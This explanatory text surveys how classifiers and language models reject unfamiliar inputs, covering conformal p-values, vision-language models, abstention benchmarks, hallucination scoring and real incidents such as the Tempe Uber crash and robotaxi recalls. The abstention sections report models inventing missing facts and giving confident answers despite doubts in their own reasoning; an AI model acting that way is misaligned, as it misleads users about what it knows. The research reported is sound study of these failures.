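*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee on the share of unknown inputs that a program rejects. One of its examples is a classifier that sorts insects from freshwater samples so that scientists can track environmental change. The scientists have a clean sample, which contains only known species, and an unlabelled field sample, which also contains some unknown ones. They also have a reasonable estimate of α, the unknown share of the field sample.

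For any threshold, let $A_0$ be the share of the clean sample that the program accepts, $A_m$ the share of the mixed sample, and $A_u$ the share of unknown insects. Since the mixed sample contains both kinds,

$$A_m = (1-\alpha)A_0 + \alpha A_u, \quad\text{so}\quad A_u = \frac{A_m - (1-\alpha)A_0}{\alpha}$$

The scientists can measure everything on the right without identifying any unknown insects. Suppose α is 0.2, and at some threshold the program accepts 95% of the clean sample and 78% of the mixed one. Then it accepts (0.78 − 0.8 × 0.95) / 0.2, or 10%, of the unknown insects. If a stricter threshold accepts 90% of the clean sample and 73% of the mixed one, the share of unknown insects accepted falls to 5%. With a better detection score, the program would reject fewer known insects while still accepting only 5% of the unknown ones, but the method works with any score.

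Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. If chance raises the measured $A_m$ by one percentage point, the estimate for unknown insects rises by five. Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the true rejection rate is within five percentage points of the target if each sample is large enough. Each sample needs about 7,900 insects when half of the mixed sample is unknown, about 315,000 when a tenth is, and 35 million when a hundredth is.

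In tests on artificial data, the method often fell short of its target of rejecting 95% of unknown inputs when the samples were small and α was low. It generally reached the target when both were larger.

If the scientists know only an upper limit on α, they can use that limit instead. With a limit of 0.4 in the example, the first threshold appears to accept 52.5% of the unknown insects when it really accepts 10%, so they would choose a much stricter threshold. The guarantee still holds as long as unknown insects tend to look less familiar than known ones, but the program rejects more known insects than it needs to.

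The guarantee still holds if the share of unknown insects later changes, but not if the kinds of unknown insects change. If a new species arrives in the river after the scientists have set the threshold, the program may accept every specimen of it. Fang and colleagues object that engineers may not have inputs from the place of use during training, which both this method and Goldwasser and colleagues' method need.

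### Conformal p-values

When engineers have only known inputs, they can still guarantee a limit on false alarms, which are known inputs that the program rejects. They hold back *n* known inputs for calibration and compare each new input *x* with them. If *s* is a detection score that is high for familiar inputs, the conformal p-value, as *ConfHit* (2026) defines it, is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration inputs with } s(x_i) \le s(x)}{n+1}$$

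Suppose a program scores two of its 99 calibration photographs as at least as strange as a new photograph. The new photograph's p-value is then (1 + 2) / (99 + 1), or 0.03, so the program would reject it if it rejects inputs with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

If the new photograph is of a known class and comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked by score. The program rejects it only if it is among the five strangest, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the data or the quality of the score, but it requires the calibration and new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If users start uploading more blurred dogs, the false-alarm rate may rise above 5%.

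In practice this is almost the same as the usual way of setting a threshold. With 1,000 held-out photographs, engineers would reject any input that scores below the 50th-lowest score instead of the 51st-lowest.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have drawn. With sets of 99 photographs, about one in eleven produces a threshold that rejects more than 8% of known inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) therefore develops p-values whose guarantee applies to the particular data engineers have. The method also gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate at every threshold at once, so engineers can compare thresholds before choosing one.

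A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the input has a 3% chance of being known. If 10 of 1,000 uploads are unknown, a program with a 5% false-alarm rate rejects about 50 of the 990 known ones. Even if it also catches eight of the unknown inputs, most of its rejections are mistakes. Bates and colleagues show how to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejections that are mistakes. This takes some care because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set and so are not independent.

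None of these calculations limits how many unknown inputs the program accepts. The p-value compares a new input only with known ones, so a photograph of a fox that looks more familiar than 60 of the 99 calibration photographs gets a p-value of at least 0.61, and the program accepts it. If engineers replaced the detection score with a random number, the program would still reject at most 5% of known inputs, but it would also accept at least 95% of unknown ones.

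## Do large pretrained models still need to reject inputs?

The cat-and-dog program was trained only on photographs of cats and dogs, so an airplane is new to it. The training data for a model built from much of the web's images and text includes many examples of airplanes, foxes and bicycles. Fewer inputs are new to such a model, but this does not by itself show that it no longer needs to reject any.

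Li and colleagues concede that extensive pretraining generally makes unknown inputs easier to detect. But people use these models for particular jobs, such as choosing among twenty product names or answering questions about a bank account. An input can fall outside the job even if the training data contained thousands like it.

### Class names supplied at the time of use

A vision-language model contains one network for images and one for text. Engineers train the two together on images and their captions, so that an image and its caption end up with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers much like the features described earlier. An engineer can then build a classifier without any further training, just by typing in class names. The program works in four steps:

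1. It computes an embedding for each name, often inside a phrase such as "a photo of a dog".
2. It computes an embedding for the image.
3. It measures how similar the image's embedding is to each name's, usually by the cosine of the angle between them.
4. It returns the most similar name.

Researchers call such classifiers "open-vocabulary" because the engineer can type any names. The fourth step, however, compares the image only with the names on the list. Suppose the names are "cat" and "dog", and an image of an airplane has a similarity of 0.18 to the first and 0.16 to the second. The program returns "cat". "Airplane" might have scored 0.30, but it was not on the list. If the program multiplies the similarities by 100 before applying the softmax, "cat" gets a probability of 0.88, as in the original cat-and-dog program.

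In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) call a class unknown if it is missing from the list of names given to the model, whatever the model saw in training. They tested six such classifiers, including the widely used CLIP, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each classifier labelled every image twice, first with all thousand class names on the list and then with the correct one removed. Every label in the second round was therefore wrong, so a good detection score would be lower in that round than in the first.

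With CLIP and the largest softmax probability as the score, a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct labels from the first round also accepted about 69% of the wrong labels from the second. The best combination, LanguageBind with a score based on entropy, accepted about 53% of them. (These shares are calculated from the precision Miller and colleagues report, 46% and 58% respectively.) A stricter threshold can make 95% of the accepted labels correct, but even with the best combination it rejects 89% of the correct labels.

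This test is hard because many of the unknown images are as close to a listed class as the fox is to the dog. For example, removing "malamute" leaves "Siberian husky" on the list. The precision also depends on the test having equal numbers of known and unknown images. With a tenth as many unknown images, CLIP's precision at the same threshold would be about 90%, although it would still accept 69% of the unknown images.

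Raw cosine similarity was a worse score than the softmax probability. For CLIP, its AUROC was 0.72, against 0.80 for the softmax probability. Cosine similarity keeps the overall level of the scores, which the softmax discards, but in these models that level seems to be a poor guide to whether any class name fits.

### Names for "none of these"

An obvious fix is to add labels that stand for "none of these" and reject any image that best matches one of them. For these labels, Miller and colleagues tried random strings such as "braxl" and random embeddings with the same average and spread as the embeddings of the real class names. The table shows the results for three of the six models.

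| Model | Added labels | Unknown images given a listed name | Accuracy on known images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 100% | 62% |
| CLIP | 2,500 random words | 70% | 57% |
| ImageBind | none | 100% | 77% |
| ImageBind | 2,500 random words | 46% | 68% |
| SigLIP | none | 100% | 76% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random words | 52% | 69% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random embeddings | 5% | 21% |

With ImageBind, the random words caught more than half of the unknown images but also removed about 4,200 correct labels. In some models, they mostly caught unknown images whose scores were already low enough for a threshold to reject. The random embeddings nearly solved the problem of unknown images for SigLIP, but only because the program then rejected most known images too.

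Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it, had the same problem. Most of the seven that Miller and colleagues tested already had an extra label for the background. Even so, when they removed the names of the objects in a picture from the list of possible labels, the detectors produced between 20 and 300 wrongly labelled boxes per image, counting boxes with low scores. Adding a hundred random embeddings to a detector called Detic reduced these errors from 495,200 to zero, but also reduced its correct detections from 14,670 to 371.

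Using the whole dictionary as the list of class names would leave no object without a name, but it could also cause more errors. When Miller and colleagues added related names to ImageNet's thousand, the classifiers became worse at both labelling known images and detecting unknown ones. Each extra name gives a known image another chance to match the wrong word. A longer list also changes the task, because someone who wants to separate cats from dogs must decide how to treat an image labelled "whiskers".

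The 2026 experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues showed that adding the correct names of the unknown classes can work well, but this requires knowing all of those classes in advance. Guessed names caught far fewer of the unknown images.

### Requests outside an assistant's task

A language model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Companies build specialised assistants on general language models. A bank may want its assistant to answer questions about payments and turn down a request for a sonnet, even though the underlying model can write one and probably saw many in training. The bank decides what is out of scope, and it can show what is in scope by supplying examples.

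Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, propose a detector that needs only such examples. They use two versions of the language model Gemma 2, with two and nine billion parameters, and leave the model itself unchanged. The detector works as follows:

1. At each layer, a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) translates the model's internal activity into about 16,000 features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic.
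2. The detector ignores features that are active on too much ordinary text and keeps the ten strongest of the rest.
3. From the in-scope examples, it estimates the probability that one feature follows another in the next layer.
4. For a new text, it averages −ln *p* over these transitions and rejects the text if the average is high. A transition with a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.001 contributes 6.9.

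They compared it with a baseline that fine-tunes a copy of the model on in-scope text and measures how much more probability the copy assigns to a new text than the original does. This ratio avoids part of the likelihood paradox, because a text that is easy to predict gets a high probability from both models. The table gives AUROC for three of the tests.

| In scope | Out of scope | Detector, 2B | Detector, 9B | Baseline, 2B | Baseline, 9B |
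|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | film reviews | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| One topic of news | other topics (average of four tests) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 150 kinds of request | other requests | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The detector was clearly better at separating topics within the news, but worse on the easy test with film reviews. With the smaller model, it did poorly on the third test, CLINC150, which is the closest to a real assistant. Shaheen and Mendelson think the 150 kinds of request in CLINC150 differ too finely for the detector's features to distinguish. The requests cover banking, authentication problems, mechanical instructions and other topics, so almost any new request resembles one of them.

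Some of the detector's errors on news articles are debatable. When business news was in scope, it accepted an article about Intel's rising profits. This counted as an error because the dataset labels the article as science and technology, but most readers would probably call it business news as well.

### Questions that have no answer

A language model does not need an extra output for "unknown", because it can already write "I don't know" or "none of these options is correct". A program that reads only the model's probabilities for the letters A to D prevents this, so it picks a letter even when a multiple-choice question has no correct option. A model that can answer freely still has to abstain on the right questions.

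Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested this with 20 datasets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. They evaluated 20 models and grouped the unanswerable questions into six overlapping types:

- **Answer unknown:** nobody has established the answer.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
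- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal views.
- **Underspecified context:** a necessary fact is missing. In one example, a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight.
- **Underspecified intent:** it is unclear what the user wants to know.

Three of the datasets consist of mathematics and science questions from standard tests, with everything before the final question deleted. A smaller language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

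Recall varied from almost perfect on a set of questions about unknowable things to almost zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Model size hardly mattered, and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version.

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, did worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they derive from, and abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics, the main focus of their training. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and then solved the problem. Letting one of them reason at greater length raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and declined on another.

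Training that rewards verifiably correct answers probably makes models less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues examined an open model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of its training. Training on example responses and human preferences generally improved abstention, except where context was missing, but the final stage, which rewards correct answers, reduced it. Training that rewards only definite answers may teach a model to give one even when the question doesn't have one.

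The models seem to have at least some of the information they need to abstain. Their written reasoning often expressed doubts that the final answer left out, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. In AbstentionBench, instructions that described when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness.

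Reasoning does not always reduce abstention. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presents a test of short factual questions, reports that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Every SimpleQA question has an answer that the model may or may not have learned, whereas many AbstentionBench questions cannot be answered by anyone. The models tested in AbstentionBench also date from 2024 and early 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how often current models abstain.

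A detection score based on familiarity would not be enough for inputs like the deleted-context questions, because a school mathematics problem still looks like one when its first two sentences are missing.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests encourage models to guess. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

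They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions to existing benchmarks. If a wrong answer loses nine points, for example, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. A peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

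OpenAI, where three of the four researchers work, gives an example from SimpleQA in its article *Why language models hallucinate*. The last two rows of the table below show results per 100 questions, calculated from the article's figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Score without a penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs one point | −4 | −51 |

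The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors. Even with its abstentions, the newer model was unreliable when it did answer, getting 26 of 48 questions wrong. The comparison supports the point about scoring, but it also shows that a company can train a model to abstain much more often even though most benchmarks still give no credit for abstaining.

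Models in 2026 still seem to vary widely in how often they abstain. The website Live in the Future gives second-hand "hallucination rates" of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. These rates presumably cover only the questions that a model did not get right, since the site also says that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all the questions correctly. If so, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions and abstained on about 6%.

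### What is outside the training data?

An engineer can check whether "airplane" was among the cat-and-dog program's training classes. But developers of large language models often keep their training data secret, and even when they publish it, it is too large and varied to summarise. Shaheen and Mendelson note that training on so much of the web blurs the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text.

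A question can also look familiar even when its answer is missing from the training data. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Its training data surely included many statements about birthdays, but one person's birthday does not help predict another's.

They derive how often a model should make such errors after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a large collection of text. Suppose the training data contains *N* examples of facts that follow no pattern, and a share *s* of the examples are facts that occur only once. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is then at least

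$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If *s* is 20% and *N* is 100 million, the bound is about 18% minus δ. The bound depends on *s* because the share of facts seen once estimates how often the next question will concern a fact never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A larger collection of text adds facts, but if a fifth of them still appear only once, the bound hardly changes.

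The theorem does not make such errors inevitable in a finished system. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise returns "I don't know". This program never makes up an answer, but it can answer very few questions.

A language model can sometimes answer a question even if its wording is new. Kalai and colleagues suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training data and may mislead some models, but a model that has learned how units of weight work can answer it. Whether a model can answer a question therefore often depends less on whether the question was in its training data than on whether what the model has learned, together with the information in the question, is enough.

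Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, apply detection scores to language models without defining the training distribution. They treat the choice of each token as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. One of their two scores measures how far the network's features would have to move before another token became the top choice. If the top logit is 3 higher than another token's, and the weight vectors for the two tokens are 1.5 apart, that distance is 3 / 1.5, or 2. The detector scales these distances, averages them over the alternative tokens and all the steps of the answer, and flags answers with a low average.

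Both scores require the average of the network's training features, which is impractical to compute for a web-sized dataset. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point in feature space where the logits of all the tokens are as close to equal as possible. In the Llama model they tested, this point is zero, so the detector uses no information about the training data beyond what is already in the network's weights.

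On three sets of reasoning questions and two models, Llama and Qwen, the distance score separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.78. The AUROC for perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable an answer is under the model that produced it, was between 0.62 and 0.73. The largest softmax probability worked moderately well on Llama but was no better than guessing on Qwen. Liu and colleagues add that the advantage of their scores can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

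They count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, and their reasoning questions all have correct answers. The results therefore show that scores built to detect unknown inputs can help predict a language model's mistakes. Recognising an unanswerable question is a different task, because a model asked for the dog's dose might assume a weight and then assign high probability to every token of the calculation.

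## What has happened when deployed systems met inputs they had no class for?

In a benchmark, researchers choose the unknown inputs and know which ones the program should reject. Nobody does this for a car on a public road or a camera in a school, so most public evidence about failures there comes from accident investigations and from the defect reports that companies file with regulators. In several of these cases, the system detected that something was unfamiliar or doubtful but then responded badly.

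### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the system was in control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

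The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant an unknown object. It used the "other" label, which an ordinary classifier lacks, repeatedly as it approached the woman.

A further part of the system used the label to predict where the object would go. It normally combined the object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was to follow its lane. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes three rules that mattered in this crash:

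- An object labelled "other" had no goal. The system treated it as standing still, and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it was already directly in the car's path.
- When an object's label changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The system could still predict that person's path from their movement, but only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

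The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the system never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | standing still, or along the next lane |
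| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds it no longer could, and it detected an emergency only at that point. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system could not prevent the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

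The car had enough time to stop. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. It covers that distance in 2.1 seconds at that speed, so it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before it would have reached the woman. The system had detected her 3.5 seconds before that point.

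Returning "other" more often would not have saved her, and might have made the predictions worse. The label was reasonable for an object that the classifier could not identify. But the NTSB explains that the system also had no direction of travel for an unknown object, so it treated the object as not moving. Although the classifier could leave the object's class open, the part of the system that predicted its path made a closed-world assumption about its movement, just as Reiter's airline database treats a missing entry as a missing flight.

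The system could have measured her movement instead. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 7 metres in 5.2 seconds, and two or three recorded positions are enough to show the direction. But the system discarded those positions each time it changed her label, even though its sensors tracked her until the crash.

The system had classes for both "pedestrian" and "bicycle", so the woman did not strictly belong to an unknown class. It failed to recognise a known kind of road user in an unusual arrangement and place. Uber could at least have foreseen the place, because its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from junctions.

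After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and it removed the one-second delay. The new software included other changes too. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through it and reported that, in this simulation, the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Because the new software recognised her as a pedestrian, Uber's simulation doesn't show whether better treatment of "other" would have been enough.

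The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests, and Volvo's simulations suggest the braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The classifier's failure led to a death only because these other safeguards were missing too.

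### Robotaxi recalls in 2026

A robotaxi has no operator to take the wheel, so its response to a doubtful input matters even more. In the United States, companies that recall vehicles must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes it.

The closest parallel to Tempe occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. As in Tempe, the system had registered uncertainty, so a better detection score would not have helped unless Waymo had also programmed the car to stop.

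Waymo's interim remedy, applied to 3,791 vehicles, kept the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, but did not change how they responded to a flooded road. The company was still working on a final remedy. If engineers can't make a system handle an unknown input safely, trying to keep the system from encountering it is a legitimate alternative, although in this case it depends on forecasts and maps to predict where the water will be.

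On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox drove into thick smoke that hid a fire scene firefighters had not yet closed off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and a remote operator then guided it back out. Carscoops' *Firefighters Had To Cone Off The Fire* (2026) reports that, according to Zoox, there were no injuries and no similar events. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

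Zoox described its update as an improvement to the software's existing ability to detect smoke, so smoke was not entirely new to it. The case resembles the ink on a skin lesion in the first section. Smoke can hide things a driver needs to see, whether or not the software has a class for it. A system that detected how little of the road it could still see might have slowed down before entering the scene, so this is probably the recall in which a working "unknown" would have helped most.

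But stopping is not always safe. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) quotes a letter to robotaxi companies from Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA. He wrote that robotaxis had driven into active emergency scenes several times and had failed to recognise flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He also complained that they had blocked ambulances and firefighters. A car that stops for everything unfamiliar would presumably do this more often.

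Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after some drove into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

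That "and/or" makes it impossible to tell how much an "unknown" output would have helped. It might have slowed a car that failed to recognise the zone, but not one that recognised the zone and entered it anyway to avoid something else. The report's field for the cause of the defect is blank. Waymo's remedy covers both possibilities, and the cars now also slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone. They can therefore respond without being certain, which the system in Tempe could not do.

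NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers an earlier Waymo recall, in 2025, over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. The regulator had cited 16 reports of such collisions since December 2022, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update* quotes Waymo as attributing the collisions to either the way the car detected the object or the way it responded. Here too, the evidence doesn't settle whether recognition failed, although a chain across a driveway is an obvious example of an object that a classifier might have no label for.

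### The school alert in Baltimore County

Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, a program that searches images from thousands of security cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School who was holding a crumpled bag of chips. Police officers pointed guns at him and handcuffed him, as he describes in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

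The sequence of events is well established. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert raises the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Safety staff look at the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

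The principal, who had not seen the cancellation, had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image. The state's inspector general for education found that doing this on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation, according to The Banner, a local news outlet.

The reason for the alert is much less certain. A spokesperson for the company that makes the program said that the lighting on the bag and other image problems made the bag look like a gun. According to the inspector general's report, however, the system did not detect the bag as a threat and responded instead to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand. News stories that say the program "mistook a bag of chips for a gun" in effect repeat the company's explanation.

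Engineers could test these explanations by running the program on altered copies of the image, for example with the bag removed but the hand unchanged, or with the same bag in better light. The Banner's article mentions no such test. Until somebody publishes one, the cause can only be inferred from how the image looks to people, and the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved show that a network can rely on features quite different from the ones people notice.

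On either explanation, the alert was an ordinary false alarm, because the bag did not belong to an unknown class. A program that only classifies objects as "gun" or "not a gun" has a correct answer for every object, and for a bag of chips that answer is "not a gun".

An "unknown" output would probably have sent the image to the same safety staff, who reviewed the actual alert and cancelled it within about two minutes. An "unknown" output could have changed the outcome only if the district had sent doubtful alerts to those reviewers alone. Fifteen people received this alert, ten of them in the police department. The district says it sends alerts to staff other than the reviewers only to keep them informed, but the principal acted on one. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

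The Banner also reports that Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. The reviewers' main job was therefore to cancel alerts. Some of the alerts that needed no call may still have been correct, such as detections of a gun carried by a police officer.

### Network attacks and new malware

People who defend computer networks have the same problem on a larger scale when they use intrusion detection systems, which monitor traffic for attacks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed that operators rarely used machine learning for this, despite a great deal of academic research. They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks machine learning does well. Machine learning is good at finding things that resemble its training data, and a new attack may not resemble any earlier one.

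A classifier trained on recorded network attacks labels a new attack "normal" if it has more in common with normal traffic than with those recordings. Engineers can instead train a detector on normal traffic alone and have it flag anything unfamiliar as "unknown". But networks constantly carry new software and new patterns of use, most of them harmless, so an analyst still has to find out whether the flagged traffic is an attack.

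Checking a detector's alarms can take a lot of work. Suppose ten of a million daily connections belong to a new attack. A detector that flags all ten and 0.5% of the rest gives the analyst about 5,000 false alarms, or about 500 for each attack connection.

Sommer and Paxson discuss a whole field, so they do not identify an incident in which rejection would have changed the outcome. Their observation about practice is also sixteen years old and may not describe current products. But the difficulty they identified applies to any kind of classifier, because a training set can't contain an attack that nobody has invented.

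Malicious software, or malware, raises a related problem because its developers keep changing it. Analysts group malware into families that share code or behaviour. If a classifier sorts samples into ten known families, an eleventh family is an unknown class. The classifier will assign its samples to one of the ten when it should reject them. If a classifier only chooses between "malicious" and "harmless", the same samples still have a correct label, so they are a covariate shift. This classifier may label them harmless. Ideally, it should recognise them as malicious, and reject them only if it can't.

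Engineers can use conformal p-values, calculated separately for each known family, to look for samples of new families. An analyst can then label the samples that the program rejects, and the engineers can add any new families to the classifier, as in Bendale and Boult's open-world recognition.

The usual guarantee on false alarms is weak here, because new versions of known families also appear, and the program may reject those too. A rising rejection rate can be a sign that the classifier is out of date, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a new family or a changed old one. A new family that copies most of its code from a known one may pass the check.

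### How often do unknown inputs cause errors?

The crash, the recalls and the school alert all became public because something went wrong. If a car meets a sofa on the road, labels it "other" and drives safely around it, nobody files a report. These records are therefore no basis for estimating how often systems meet inputs they have no class for, or how often they handle such inputs well.

The numbers in recall reports can mislead readers about how often a failure occurs. Waymo's report on construction zones covers 3,871 vehicles and lists the estimated share with the defect as 100%, presumably because they all had the affected software. It describes 13 entries into construction zones and mentions other events, but does not give the number of zones the cars passed through or avoided correctly.

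Many errors have nothing to do with unfamiliar inputs. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past school buses that were stopped with their lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had already stopped or slowed for the bus. But after an August software update changed how the system predicted the behaviour of others, it sometimes determined that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The system had recognised the bus, so an "unknown" output would have made no difference. Zoox recalled 332 vehicles the same month for crossing lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*), which also doesn't suggest an unfamiliar object.

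From Uber's records, the NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving the company's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two, a passing pedestrian damaged a stopped test car. The test car struck something in the other two. In one, the operator had taken over and steered into a parked car to avoid oncoming traffic. In the other, the car hit a bent bollard that leaned into its lane, which may have been an object the system did not recognise. At most one of the 37 looks like a failure on an unfamiliar input, and the count leaves out trips on which nothing happened. To estimate how often the system fails on unfamiliar inputs, a company would have to pick ordinary trips at random and have people search the recordings for objects outside the system's list, including the ones it handled well.

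## When should a system refuse to classify, and what does refusing cost?

Rejecting an input avoids a possible wrong label, but someone then has to go without an answer or get one another way. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when rejection is worthwhile for inputs that belong to one of the known classes.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and a rejection costs *d*. If the most probable class has probability *p*, a program that returns this class is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of answering is also 1 − *p*. Rejecting costs *d* whatever the input shows. The program should therefore reject when

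$$1 - p > d, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < 1 - d$$

If *d* is 0.2, so that five rejections are as bad as one error, the threshold is 0.8. The cat-and-dog program then rejects a photograph when it assigns "cat" a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. If *d* is 0.5 or more, the program should never reject, because one of the two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5.

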